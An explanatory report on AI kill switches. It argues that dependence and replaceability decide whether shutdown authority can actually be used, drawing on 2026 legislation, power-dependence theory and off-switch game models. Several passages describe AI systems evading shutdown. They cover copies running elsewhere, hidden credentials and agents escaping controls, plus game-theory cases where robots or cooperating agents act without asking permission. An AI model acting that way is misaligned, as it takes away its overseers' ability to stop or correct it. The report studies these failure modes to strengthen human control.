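# Replaceability and the power to shut down: when an off switch can be used

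## What an off switch needs in order to work

An off switch, in the broad sense, is any means by which an authorised party can stop a system or remove a person from a role. Examples include the stop button on a machine tool, a board's power to dismiss a chief executive, and a cloud company's power to revoke a program's login credentials. Replaceability is how easily and quickly something else can take over the work of whatever was stopped or removed. It affects whether an off switch can be used because anything worth running does some good, which is lost when it stops unless something else can take over. A firm with a valid right to end a bad contract may still let it run if it has no other supplier, whereas it would lose little by ending the contract if another supplier could start that afternoon.

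The removal cost, D, is everything the holder of a switch loses by using it, including what goes undone until a replacement works. A fallback is a person, procedure or system that can take over when the current one stops. Formal authority is the recognised right to remove or shut down, whether or not anyone could bear to use it. Effective power is the ability to do so at a removal cost the holder would accept when there is reason to act. A board can keep formal authority over a chief executive long after it has lost effective power. In 2026 members of the United States Congress introduced bills to require "kill switches" on the most capable artificial intelligence models, and a law of that kind can grant formal authority without effective power.

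### From a danger to a stop

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen payments for fraud, and the system starts letting through transfers to a criminal group. Someone has to notice, and someone with authority has to decide that the evidence is strong enough to justify shutting the system down. The order has to reach the system, which may run on another company's servers, and the system has to stop. The bank then has to screen payments by hand, delay them, or let them through unscreened.

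Each step can fail by itself. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its automated monitors against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitors missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Deciding is difficult because, as Hall points out in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, people may have to act before they have all the information. OpenAI has dealt with this by making a pause the default. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitors flag an agent (a model that takes actions by itself over many steps), staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This default suits an agent that nobody needs for an afternoon, but at the bank it would hold up every customer's payments each time an alarm went unresolved.

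A shutdown order may need to travel only a short distance. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that one could literally unplug a cable locally, but he thought a worldwide stop was "an almost impossible thing to do".

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reduce the sequence to four stages: detect, understand, decide and intervene. They add that the stages can overlap, since an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. The bank's last step, living without the system, comes after all four, but a manager who expects it to go badly will hesitate when deciding whether to intervene.

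A dangerous system might still be running for any of three reasons, which look much the same from outside. First, the system may be resisting shutdown. AI researchers have extensively studied corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resistance. One example is the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a machine that can choose whether to let a person turn it off. Second, the shutdown order may not be getting through, because nobody knows where the system runs or because copies of it run elsewhere. Third, the system may be within reach and willing to obey, but nobody shuts it down because whoever controls the switch cannot do without the system.

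Replaceability matters when a system's owners cannot do without it, a problem that needs its own remedies. Better training may make a system more willing to stop, and better engineering may help the shutdown order reach it, but neither gives the bank another way to screen payments. The failures can also combine. A system with some reason to keep operating does not need to block a shutdown order if it can become too important for its owners to shut down.

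### Safe states

Part of the removal cost is the harm that stopping does directly. Safety engineers therefore look for a safe state, a condition they can put a system into that causes no serious harm. A lathe's operator can reach one at any moment by cutting the power. The spindle runs down, and although the workpiece may be scrap, the stopped machine is harmless. An airliner's engine cut-off controls also work at any height, but an aircraft without thrust starts to come down wherever it is. Its safe state is on the ground, so the crew has to land before anyone can safely turn the engines off.

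Industrial shutdown systems depend on someone doing this thinking beforehand. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes as its model the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions turn hazardous. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has one big switch that stops all the machines, but that for AI such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

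Shutting down a general-purpose model safely is difficult partly because it has many uses. A student's essay helper can safely stop mid-sentence, but a program that monitors patients on a hospital ward may not be safe to stop abruptly. Both may run on the same model, so a developer that turns the model off stops both, perhaps without knowing that the ward uses it.

A safe state does not make a thing replaceable. The owner of a stopped lathe is out of danger and still has no lathe.

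### A strong claim and a weak one

People who tie shutdown to replaceability may be making a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that without a replacement, formal authority to shut a system down can't be used in practice. The weak claim is that people can still shut the system down, but they lose more by doing so when it is hard to replace.

A counterexample could refute the strong form, and the lathe is nearly one. A workshop with only one lathe will still turn it off when it catches an apprentice's sleeve. A defender of the strong form therefore has to limit the claim to services that people cannot go without even briefly, where D is larger than any harm the holder will believe in before it happens. The lathe is consistent with the weak form, which allows that a holder will accept a large loss to avoid a larger one. Supporting the weak form requires evidence that, for dangers of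 similar size, people act later or less often as D rises.

D also depends on how much an order covers. An order can stop one model or one person (individual removal) or every system of that kind (class removal). A hospital that suspends one surgeon can pass the operating list to the others, but it has to stop surgery if it suspends them all. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026 was an individual removal. An order to halt every frontier model, meaning the most capable systems of the day, would be a class removal, and one company's customers could not switch to a rival's model. An individual removal can become a class removal if the substitutes have the same fault as the model they replace, because the reason for stopping that model is then a reason for stopping them too.

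### The argument as applied to AI

A 2023 list, which predates the current legislation, gives six reasons an AI system may be hard to unplug. The system may gain power too fast for anyone to react. Its growing power, or the harm it is heading towards, may be hard to perceive. It may have enough redundant parts that no single failure stops it. It may have defences, such as weapons, hacking, publicity or legal protection. It may copy itself or grow. Other things of value may also depend on it, as depositors and borrowers depend on a bank that is too big to fail.

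Speed and concealment disrupt the early steps of a shutdown, redundancy and copying interfere with carrying out the order, and defences are a form of resistance. Dependence affects the people who control the switch. It makes stopping the system less worthwhile and gives everyone whose livelihood or comfort depends on it a reason to oppose its removal, so the people who might unplug it belong to several groups that disagree. None of this requires a machine that wants to survive. Developers competing for customers have every reason to make their products reliable and widely used, which leads people to depend on them.

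Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar case in their failure-mode analysis, a study of the routes by which AI could contribute to catastrophe and of the barriers that might fail along each one. The idea that people can simply switch a computer off rests, Sienicki and Sienicki argue, on three assumptions: that someone identifies the dangerous activity in time, that it sits in components within reach, and that interrupting it does not create a greater hazard. These often hold. But an organisation can retain its legal authority and its physical access and find intervention more and more difficult because it has no workable alternative, and in that case control weakens while authority stays intact. The test they propose is whether delegation is reversible in practice. They write the capacity to intervene as

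C_int = f(L, O, A, I, D_dep, B)

where L is the ability to locate the process, O how well people can observe its behaviour, A the availability of effective authority, I the ability to isolate components, D_dep the dependence of important functions on the system, and B the independent fallback capacity. (D_dep is not the removal cost D, though one would expect D to rise with it.) They specify no form for f and no scale for its terms, so the expression works as a checklist. The entry for B has a catch in it. Redundancy can keep essential services going during a shutdown, while extra copies of the hazardous process make it harder to stop. A fallback therefore helps only so far as it is independent of the thing that has failed.

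*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) approaches the subject from safety engineering. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) models a plant or an organisation as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process through actuators and receives feedback from sensors. Safety fails when the loop no longer keeps the process within set limits. STPA, the hazard analysis method that goes with STAMP, starts from a list of losses people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could lead to them. Barrett and colleagues examine how AI could break each part of a simple loop. They leave systems with several agents, systems that modify themselves, and systems with no single controller for later.

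The study reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models defines loss of control to include losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On that wording, a government that could stop a model only by accepting a ruinous loss is a borderline case, because it can still give the command. The study also adopts the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active loss of control, where the system undermines its controllers, and passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A switch holder who cannot accept such a loss fits neither description well, since they may be watching closely and meeting no resistance. STPA can still cover this case. An analyst can include the loss of the service in the initial list of losses, alongside the harm the system might do, and a shutdown command can then itself count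 as unsafe.

These arguments are about how control could fail. They don't show how often people with a working switch have balked at using it because of what they would lose. Human institutions provide a longer record of such decisions.

### The kill-switch debate of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, giving lawmakers a recent accident to cite. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such action (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Two more bills, the Stop Rogue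 AI Act and the AI Emergency Button Act, followed in September. The British government rejected the idea that same month (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) cite a poll in which six in ten American adults rated the chance that AI will someday destroy humanity as at least a moderate risk. They complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

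California went furthest in addressing who decides on a shutdown. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations that would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

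The most detailed work on how a shutdown would happen is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could currently cut an escaped system's electricity quickly and lawfully. They set out a series of escalating responses, with cutting the power as the last resort.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
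|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Voluntary network disconnection, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
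| Compelled network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private parties control the paths, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Almost everything in the right-hand column is a case of resistance or of an order that does not arrive. Colgan and colleagues note that in two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they had lost their grid connection. Backup generators make the grid's electricity replaceable, so whoever controls the grid has less power to shut a data centre down. Colgan and colleagues consider the cost of stopping in two places. They put cutting the power last because it is the least precise and costliest response, and they allow that a developer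 may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons. They criticise current proposals for addressing who should decide but neglecting implementation.

The loss of the service has had less attention than either, though some have discussed it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted within days that the House bill raised concerns about business continuity, and McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) advised organisations to plan for a shutdown that could disrupt their daily work. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen object that a mandatory switch would bring new dangers to critical infrastructure, and they prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. Their objection has force if there is no fallback for the service being shut off. But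 resilience would also make a switch usable, so the two policies are less opposed than the headline suggests. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions cause more collateral disruption, and they want officials to look for the least disruptive measure that halts the incident.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) goes further than most of the commentary on it in planning for the loss of a model. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a graduated set of measures, including moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. A company under a shutdown order would have to tell users, so far as practicable, how the order might affect them. But these provisions do little to ensure that a replacement is available. The Secretary would not have to require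 the move to a backup, and the clause on emergency orders refers to a separate list of actions, all of which stop the model or cut off its users. Ordinary customers, who would need the backup, would have no duty to keep one. An earlier version of the same model is a reasonable fallback only if it doesn't have the same fault. In California, neither the governor's announcement nor the longer list of recommendations in the Lost Coast Outpost story includes a duty to prepare users for the loss of a model.

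Vermeer stressed the downsides of stopping more than anyone else in the debate. He told Hall that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. The House bill would change the developer's incentives with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. It would do much less to ease the decision for the Secretary, who would have to choose whether to issue the order while hospitals and payment systems were running on the model.

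## How the cost of removal weakens the power to remove

In the early 1960s, social scientists developed a general account of how depending on someone limits one's power over them. With simple arithmetic, this account can be turned into a rule for when the holder of an off switch will use it.

### Power as dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. A wholesaler may dictate terms to a village shop and plead for the business of a supermarket chain. Emerson, a sociologist, therefore treated power as a property of a relationship, and proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

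P_ab = Dep_ba

(Emerson writes dependence as D, but this report uses "Dep" to distinguish it from the removal cost.) B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls as it gets easier for B to obtain the same thing elsewhere, taking into account the cost of the alternative. The equation also holds if A and B are swapped, so two parties can have great power over each other.

Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate their play, even if none of the children understands why. A board that can think of only one possible chief executive is in B's position, and the chief executive has more power over it than if it had several plausible candidates.

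*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) relates a department's power within an organisation to how well it copes with uncertainty, how central its work is, and how easily something else could substitute for it. In Ahituv and Carmi's (2007) summary, a unit becomes more powerful as its employees become harder to replace. The evidence for the theory is modest. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Influence among university departments is also quite different from a superior's willingness to close one of them.

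*Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) distinguishes two ordinary senses of "dependence". B may depend on A in the sense that A's actions affect B, or in the stronger sense that B would lose a lot by doing without A. Only the stronger sense affects whether an off switch can be used. A bank may send every payment through a screening model and still depend on it very little in this sense, if a rival product could take over within the hour. Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to what people would lose by removing a system.

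Baldwin credits the economist Albert Hirschman with making the stronger sense precise. In 1945 Hirschman observed that a country's gain from trade equals the loss it would suffer if the trade stopped. Removing a useful AI system likewise causes a loss. But the size of that loss depends on the next best arrangement, so a good substitute reduces it without making the system any less useful.

Other writers had proposed measuring A's power over B by the changes A can cause in B's behaviour. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games* (1962) that an adequate measure must also include what A gives up to acquire or use the power, which he called its costs, and what B loses by not complying, which he called its strength. A board's threat to dismiss its chief executive can be strong, because the executive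 would lose a salary and a reputation, but also too costly for the board to carry out. An organisation chart shows neither the strength of the board's power nor its costs. The removal cost D is a cost of power in Harsanyi's sense.

Research on how people use power offers some support for the weak claim, that a higher D makes removal later or rarer. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia survey, reports that the evidence generally supports the prediction that people are more likely to use power when more is at stake and when they have less to lose by using it. Most of this evidence comes from relationships that people entered voluntarily, and researchers disagree on what counts as using power.

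### Adding up the removal cost

The removal cost has a part that the holder pays once and a part that grows until a replacement works:

D = S + ℓT

S is the one-off cost of switching, such as cancellation fees, installation, testing and retraining. ℓ is the monthly loss without the function, and T is the number of months until a replacement works.

Suppose the bank with the fraud-screening model would pay £4 million to switch, and would lose £4 million in undetected fraud and delayed payments for each month it had no model running. For the same model under the same contract, D would be about £5 million if the bank could have a replacement running in a week, £60 million if finding, testing and approving one took fourteen months, and more than £100 million if that took just over two years.

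The monthly loss is counted after any fallback is in place. If clerks screening the largest payments by hand could halve this loss, the fourteen-month figure would drop from £60 million to £32 million. A bank can therefore lower D without finding a replacement any sooner.

The formula uses the same loss for every month, but losses are seldom constant. A hospital may manage on paper records for a night and be in serious trouble by the third week, while a stock exchange may lose most in the first hour. In such cases, a sum of the losses in each period has to replace ℓT. A replacement that works but is permanently worse adds a further loss with no natural end date. T is usually the hardest term to estimate, since an organisation that has never replaced a system can only guess how long it would take.

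### How much suspicion is enough

Suppose the holder of a switch thinks there is a probability p that a system will cause harm H if it keeps running, and that removing it would prevent the harm. Leaving the system alone costs pH on average. Removing it costs D whether or not the suspicion was correct. Removal pays only when

pH > D, or equivalently p > D/H

If H is 100 and D is 5, the holder should act once the suspicion passes 5%. If D is 60, the holder should wait until the suspicion passes 60%. If D is more than 100, the holder should not act, even if certain that the harm is coming.

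Raising the threshold for shutdown from 5% to 60% can mean waiting for two more alarms. Suppose the bank starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that its screening model is compromised, and its monitor is ten times as likely to raise an alarm if the model is compromised as if it is sound. One alarm raises the probability to about 9%, a second independent alarm to about 50%, and a third to about 91%. The bank should act on the first alarm if it could switch within a week, but wait for the third if switching would take fourteen months, even though the monitor, its authority and the danger are the same in both cases.

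The threshold covers both the weak and the strong claim about replaceability. While D is below H, a rational holder needs more evidence as D rises, which is the weak claim. Once D exceeds H, no amount of evidence is enough, which is the strong claim. The workshop's only lathe is at the opposite extreme, because its D is far smaller than its H.

The rule assumes that removal works. If copies of the system are running elsewhere and removal would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles. This can make the switch useless to a holder who depends heavily on the system. With D at 60 and H at 100, the required probability rises from 60% to 120%, which is impossible to reach.

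It also matters who bears the losses. A company counts its own D, but much of H may fall on other people. If the company would bear a quarter of a harm of 100, and D is 20, it has reason to wait until it is 80% sure, although 20% would be enough if it bore all of it. An official who personally bears little of D may stop things too readily. The company's incentive to wait is an argument for letting someone other than the developer order a shutdown, though that person would still face the losses that removal would cause the public.

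Very large harms lower the threshold for removal. With D at 60 and H at 10,000, removal is worthwhile once suspicion exceeds 0.6%. Dependence of that size alone wouldn't stop a rational holder from removing a system that they gave even a 1% chance of causing such a disaster. To leave it running, they would also have to disbelieve the warning or expect to bear little of the harm. The calculation is less reassuring for a class removal, where D may grow along with H. Replaceability makes the most practical difference when D and H are of similar size, or when a danger is enormous but the evidence for it is faint.

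People may also need more evidence than the formula requires before they shut a system down. The loss from a shutdown is certain, and everyone can see who caused it. The harm that the shutdown averts never happens, so an official who was right to act may be unable to prove it.

### The off-switch game

The evidence threshold assumes that the system is passive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a machine that can disable its own off switch and examines when the machine would do better by leaving the switch alone.

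The game has two players, a robot and a human, who receive the same payoff. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure of U, the amount the human would gain or lose from an action it is considering. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

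A rational human who knows U presses the switch exactly when U is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore gets U whenever the action is good and 0 whenever it is bad. Acting at once would bring the bad outcomes along with the good ones, and switching itself off would forgo them all. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its next best option:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

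E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They compare the result to the rule that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. It would learn nothing from a switch tripped at random by lightning, so it would have no such reason to wait. The incentive to wait weakens as the robot grows more confident about U. If the robot is certain of U and the human is perfectly rational, the robot neither gains nor loses by waiting.

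Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the payoff from "off" to zero "without loss of generality". This is valid because adding the same amount to every payoff changes no player's best move, so any one outcome can serve as the zero point. But a payoff of zero can suggest that stopping loses nothing. Suppose instead that U measures the good or harm an action does compared with the system carrying on with its usual work. Pressing the switch then loses that work, so "off" has a payoff of −D.

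### Dependence in the game

The following extension is this reference's own calculation. Let U be equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10, so that the action is as likely to help as to harm. The human now presses only when the action is worse than losing the system, which means when U is below −D. For D up to 10, this happens with probability (10 − D)/20. The value of the switch is the average improvement it brings over letting every action go ahead:

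V(D) = ∫ (−D − u)/20 du, from u = −10 to u = −D, which equals (10 − D)²/40

Above 10, the human never presses and the switch is worth nothing.

| Removal cost D | How often the human presses | How often a harmful action goes ahead | Value of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 0.9 |
| 8 | 10% | 40% | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0% | 50% | 0 |

At D = 4, the human stops the worst 30% of actions, whose average value is −7. Each shutdown replaces an average loss of 7 with a loss of 4, and this gain of 3, made 30% of the time, makes the switch worth 0.9. That is 1.6 less than at D = 0. Of this difference, 1.2 is the loss from shutdowns that still take place, and 0.4 is harm from actions that are no longer bad enough to stop. At D = 12, all of the lost value is harm from actions the human doesn't stop.

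The switch loses value fastest when D is low. Raising D from 0 to 1 removes almost half a unit of the switch's value, whereas raising it from 9 to 10 removes almost nothing. The same curve means that a holder has little incentive to start reducing a high D. In this example, a holder who spends heavily to bring D down from 12 to 10 still has a worthless switch, and only further reductions would begin to restore its value.

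The robot's incentive to wait shrinks by the same amounts. Acting at once has an average payoff of 0 and switching itself off has a payoff of −D, so when D is positive, acting is the robot's best alternative to waiting. The advantage of waiting is therefore V(D), which is 2.5, 0.9 and 0 for removal costs of 0, 4 and 12.

The theorem still holds. With a rational human, having the switch is never a disadvantage at any D, and the robot never gains by disabling it. At D = 12 the robot has no reason to tamper with the switch, because nobody will press it. Even if the robot is willing to stop, the human will allow an action with a value of −10, because losing the system would be worse. This is the best option the human has, and only lowering D beforehand could have given the human a better one.

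At high D, though, the robot gains little by waiting. Suppose the delay from asking for permission loses 0.5 in value. The robot would still ask at D = 4, where waiting is worth 0.9, but at D = 6 waiting is worth only 0.4, so it would act without asking. Its goal is the same in both cases. It stops asking because the human has become unlikely to refuse, though an observer might blame a fault in its training.

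### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who sometimes presses the off switch at the wrong moment. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. In their model, mistakes are common when little is at stake and become rare as the stakes rise.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when a robot should defer to such a person. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and let β measure how erratic the human is. The robot does at least as well by waiting only if

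|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

In other words, the robot should wait if it is sufficiently unsure, and should stop waiting if it is confident or the human is unreliable. A removal cost shifts the condition. The human now weighs U against −D, so μ + D takes the place of μ:

|μ + D| ≤ σ²/(2β)

If σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5. A robot that expects an action to be worth 0.4 will wait for permission when D is 0. When D is 0.15, the sum is 0.55, and the robot does better by acting without permission. A mistaken press would now lose the system's usual work as well as the benefit of the action. Dependence only reduces the robot's reason to wait when the human is rational, but when the human is fallible, it can give the robot a reason to bypass the switch for the human's own good.

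The effect changes direction as D rises. A robot that expects a value of −0.6 will switch itself off if D is 0, wait if D is 0.3, and act at once if D is 1.2. At very high values of D, even an erratic human hardly ever presses the switch, so the robot gains almost nothing by getting round it. A more uncertain robot would wait in a wider range of cases. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot built to be less sure than its evidence warrants will be less useful.

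The figures of 0.4 and 0.15 come from Agrawal and colleagues' example of two AI agents working side by side. The pair's joint payoff is the sum of what each would achieve alone, plus a bonus of 0.15 if both act. Either agent would wait for permission if it were running alone. If one expects the other to act, it stops waiting, because being switched off would forfeit the bonus. The bonus enters the calculation exactly as D does, so in this sense agents that work well together add to each other's removal cost.

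Agrawal and colleagues show that agents which would each defer alone also defer together if their combined payoff is just the sum of their separate payoffs. Without that condition, agents may stop deferring for reasons other than a bonus. In their example, two agents manage rival advertising campaigns that share a budget, and each expects its own campaign to do well and the other's to do badly. Each would let the manager decide if it were the only agent, but together they both launch without asking, because waiting would give the manager the chance to run only the other campaign.

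### What the human cannot see

People deciding whether to shut down a system usually know less about it than the original off-switch game assumes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) gave the human and the AI different information. They found that even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goal, the best joint plan can have the AI act without asking.

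In one example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, which it crashes. Not running the code is worth 0.

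If the assistant always asks, a person on version 2.0 agrees, but a person on version 1.0 refuses because the code is worth −1 on average there. The person and the assistant then average 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern.

In this model "off" can have any payoff, so the payoff can include a removal cost. Suppose "off" is worth −D and the assistant always asks. A person on version 1.0 will refuse only while D is below 1, because refusing avoids an average harm of 1. Someone who could see that the code was modern would refuse at any D below 5. Lack of information therefore reduces the dependence at which the switch stops being usable to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. (Garber and colleagues do not make this calculation.)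 The evidence threshold leads to the same conclusion, since a holder who can't tell the dangerous case from the harmless one has to average over both.

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the person what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can pass on everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always asks. Giving the person only some of the missing information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, they let the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now asks about only one type of code instead of both.

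### Bargaining over removal

An irreplaceable party can also use its position to get what it wants. Baldwin retells a story by Norman Angell, a writer on international relations, about two men in a leaking boat far from shore. One has to row and the other has to bail. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder. The bailer replies that the rower would then drown too, which makes the threat empty even if the rower could easily carry it out.

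Most cases are less stark, and the removal cost, D, limits how much the bank will concede. Suppose the supplier of the bank's screening model raises its price or asks the bank to drop an audit. The bank is free to leave, and the supplier would hand over the data the same day. If meeting the demand would cost the bank x, the bank does better to agree as long as x is less than D. *Power and Social Exchange* (Baldwin, 1978) describes the general condition for a deal: the most one side will pay must be at least as much as the least the other will accept. Here the most the bank will pay is D.

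Concessions and tolerated danger draw on the same allowance. If the bank also thinks there is a probability p that the model will cause harm H, it will keep the model only while

pH + x < D

With D at 60, H at 100 and a 30% suspicion, the bank already accepts an expected harm of 30, so the supplier can extract at most another 30. A supplier with a safer product could extract more.

A party that is hard to remove can gain power without making a threat. *Interpersonal Power* describes a "law of anticipated reactions", by which people comply with what they expect a powerful party to want before it asks. A bank that knows it can't leave its supplier may never propose an audit. This effect is hard to observe because the records would show no demands from the supplier and no complaints from the bank. The same could happen with an AI system that had no wishes, if its owners avoided tests that might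 give them a reason to stop using it.

D sets an upper limit on concessions but predicts them poorly. In theory, the stronger party in a repeated exchange should press its advantage until the weaker one gets no more than its best alternative would provide. *Interpersonal Power* reports that people in experiments consistently stop short of this, partly because searching for alternatives is costly and partly because they feel committed to the other person and care about fairness. It is doubtful how much of that restraint carries over to contracts between large companies. The limit also applies to concessions that add up over time. A supplier that charged an extra 3 a month for two years would take 72, so a bank with a D of 60 would do better to leave at the start, if it foresaw the total and had a fairer supplier to go to.

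What the two sides might actually agree on depends also on what the supplier would lose. Call that loss v. In the bargaining model of the mathematician John Nash, equally skilled parties who can settle in money split the gain from reaching agreement evenly. Leaving the danger aside, the bank's gain from keeping the supplier is D − x and the supplier's is v + x, which are equal when

x = (D − v)/2

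When D is 60 and v is 20, the bank concedes 20. When D is 5 and v is still 20, x is −7.5, so the supplier has to offer a discount. This matches Emerson's account, in which the side that depends less on the other has the advantage.

Rausser and Swinnen note that Nash's original problem takes as given what each side gets if talks fail. In practice both sides can try to change it. In this example an incumbent gains half of any increase it causes in D, which gives some managers a motive to make themselves hard to replace. The holder of the switch gains half of any reduction it makes in D, even if it never removes anyone.

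## Knowledge that leaves with the removed party

Knowledge raises the removal cost mainly by lengthening T, the time until a replacement can do the job. A new bookkeeper can read the firm's manual in a week, but may need a year to learn which customers always pay late and why nobody closes the accounts on a Friday. Such knowledge is hard to replace when nobody has written it down, when people learn it slowly, and when it applies in only one workplace, so that no outsider already has it. Often the person who has it could not write it down if asked, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described as knowing more than we can tell.

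An organisation has a key-person risk when one person holds so much of the knowledge it needs that their departure would harm it. Managers usually associate this risk with illness or resignation, but it also weakens their power to dismiss the person, because the organisation would lose about as much by firing them as it would if they resigned.

### The truck factor

In 1994, someone asked on the mailing list for the programming language Python what readers would do if they learned that its creator, Guido van Rossum, had died. The sender had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum. Programmers later measured this kind of dependence by a project's truck factor, the number of developers who would have to quit, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble.

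Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculated it from the record of changes that software projects keep. For each file, their program gives every developer a degree of authorship:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 for the developer who created the file and 0 for anyone else, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number others have made. Developers count as authors of a file if they score at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the file's highest score. Suppose one developer created a file and has changed it ten times. A newcomer would first count as an author after making nine changes.

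The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half do, and the number of developers removed is the truck factor.

Of 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 45 had a truck factor of one and 42 had a truck factor of two, together 65% of the sample. The core of the Linux operating system had a truck factor of 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are included. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 with its thousands of user-contributed installation recipes and 2 without them.

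Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the developers. Developers of 84% of the projects with a clear answer agreed at least partly that the program had identified their main developers, but developers of only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. Developers of 27 projects disagreed, and in 21 cases they explained that others could take over. Respondents most often mentioned documentation as something that would soften the loss.

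Some of the projects had already lost a main developer. One lost the author of most of its code, and problems went unresolved for a long time until another developer offered to take charge. Another lost its main author without trouble, which a developer credited to thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects lost their core developers, and that 128 of those (41%) survived because new ones took over. *Myth* (2024) objects that even 2,000 projects are too few to show how common such departures are across open-source software.

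A project with a truck factor of one is therefore at risk, but it often survives the loss of that developer. Open-source projects have an advantage over most employers, because anyone can read the code and volunteer. When the only person who understands a company's private software leaves, the company has to replace them with someone who has never seen it.

### What it costs to replace a worker

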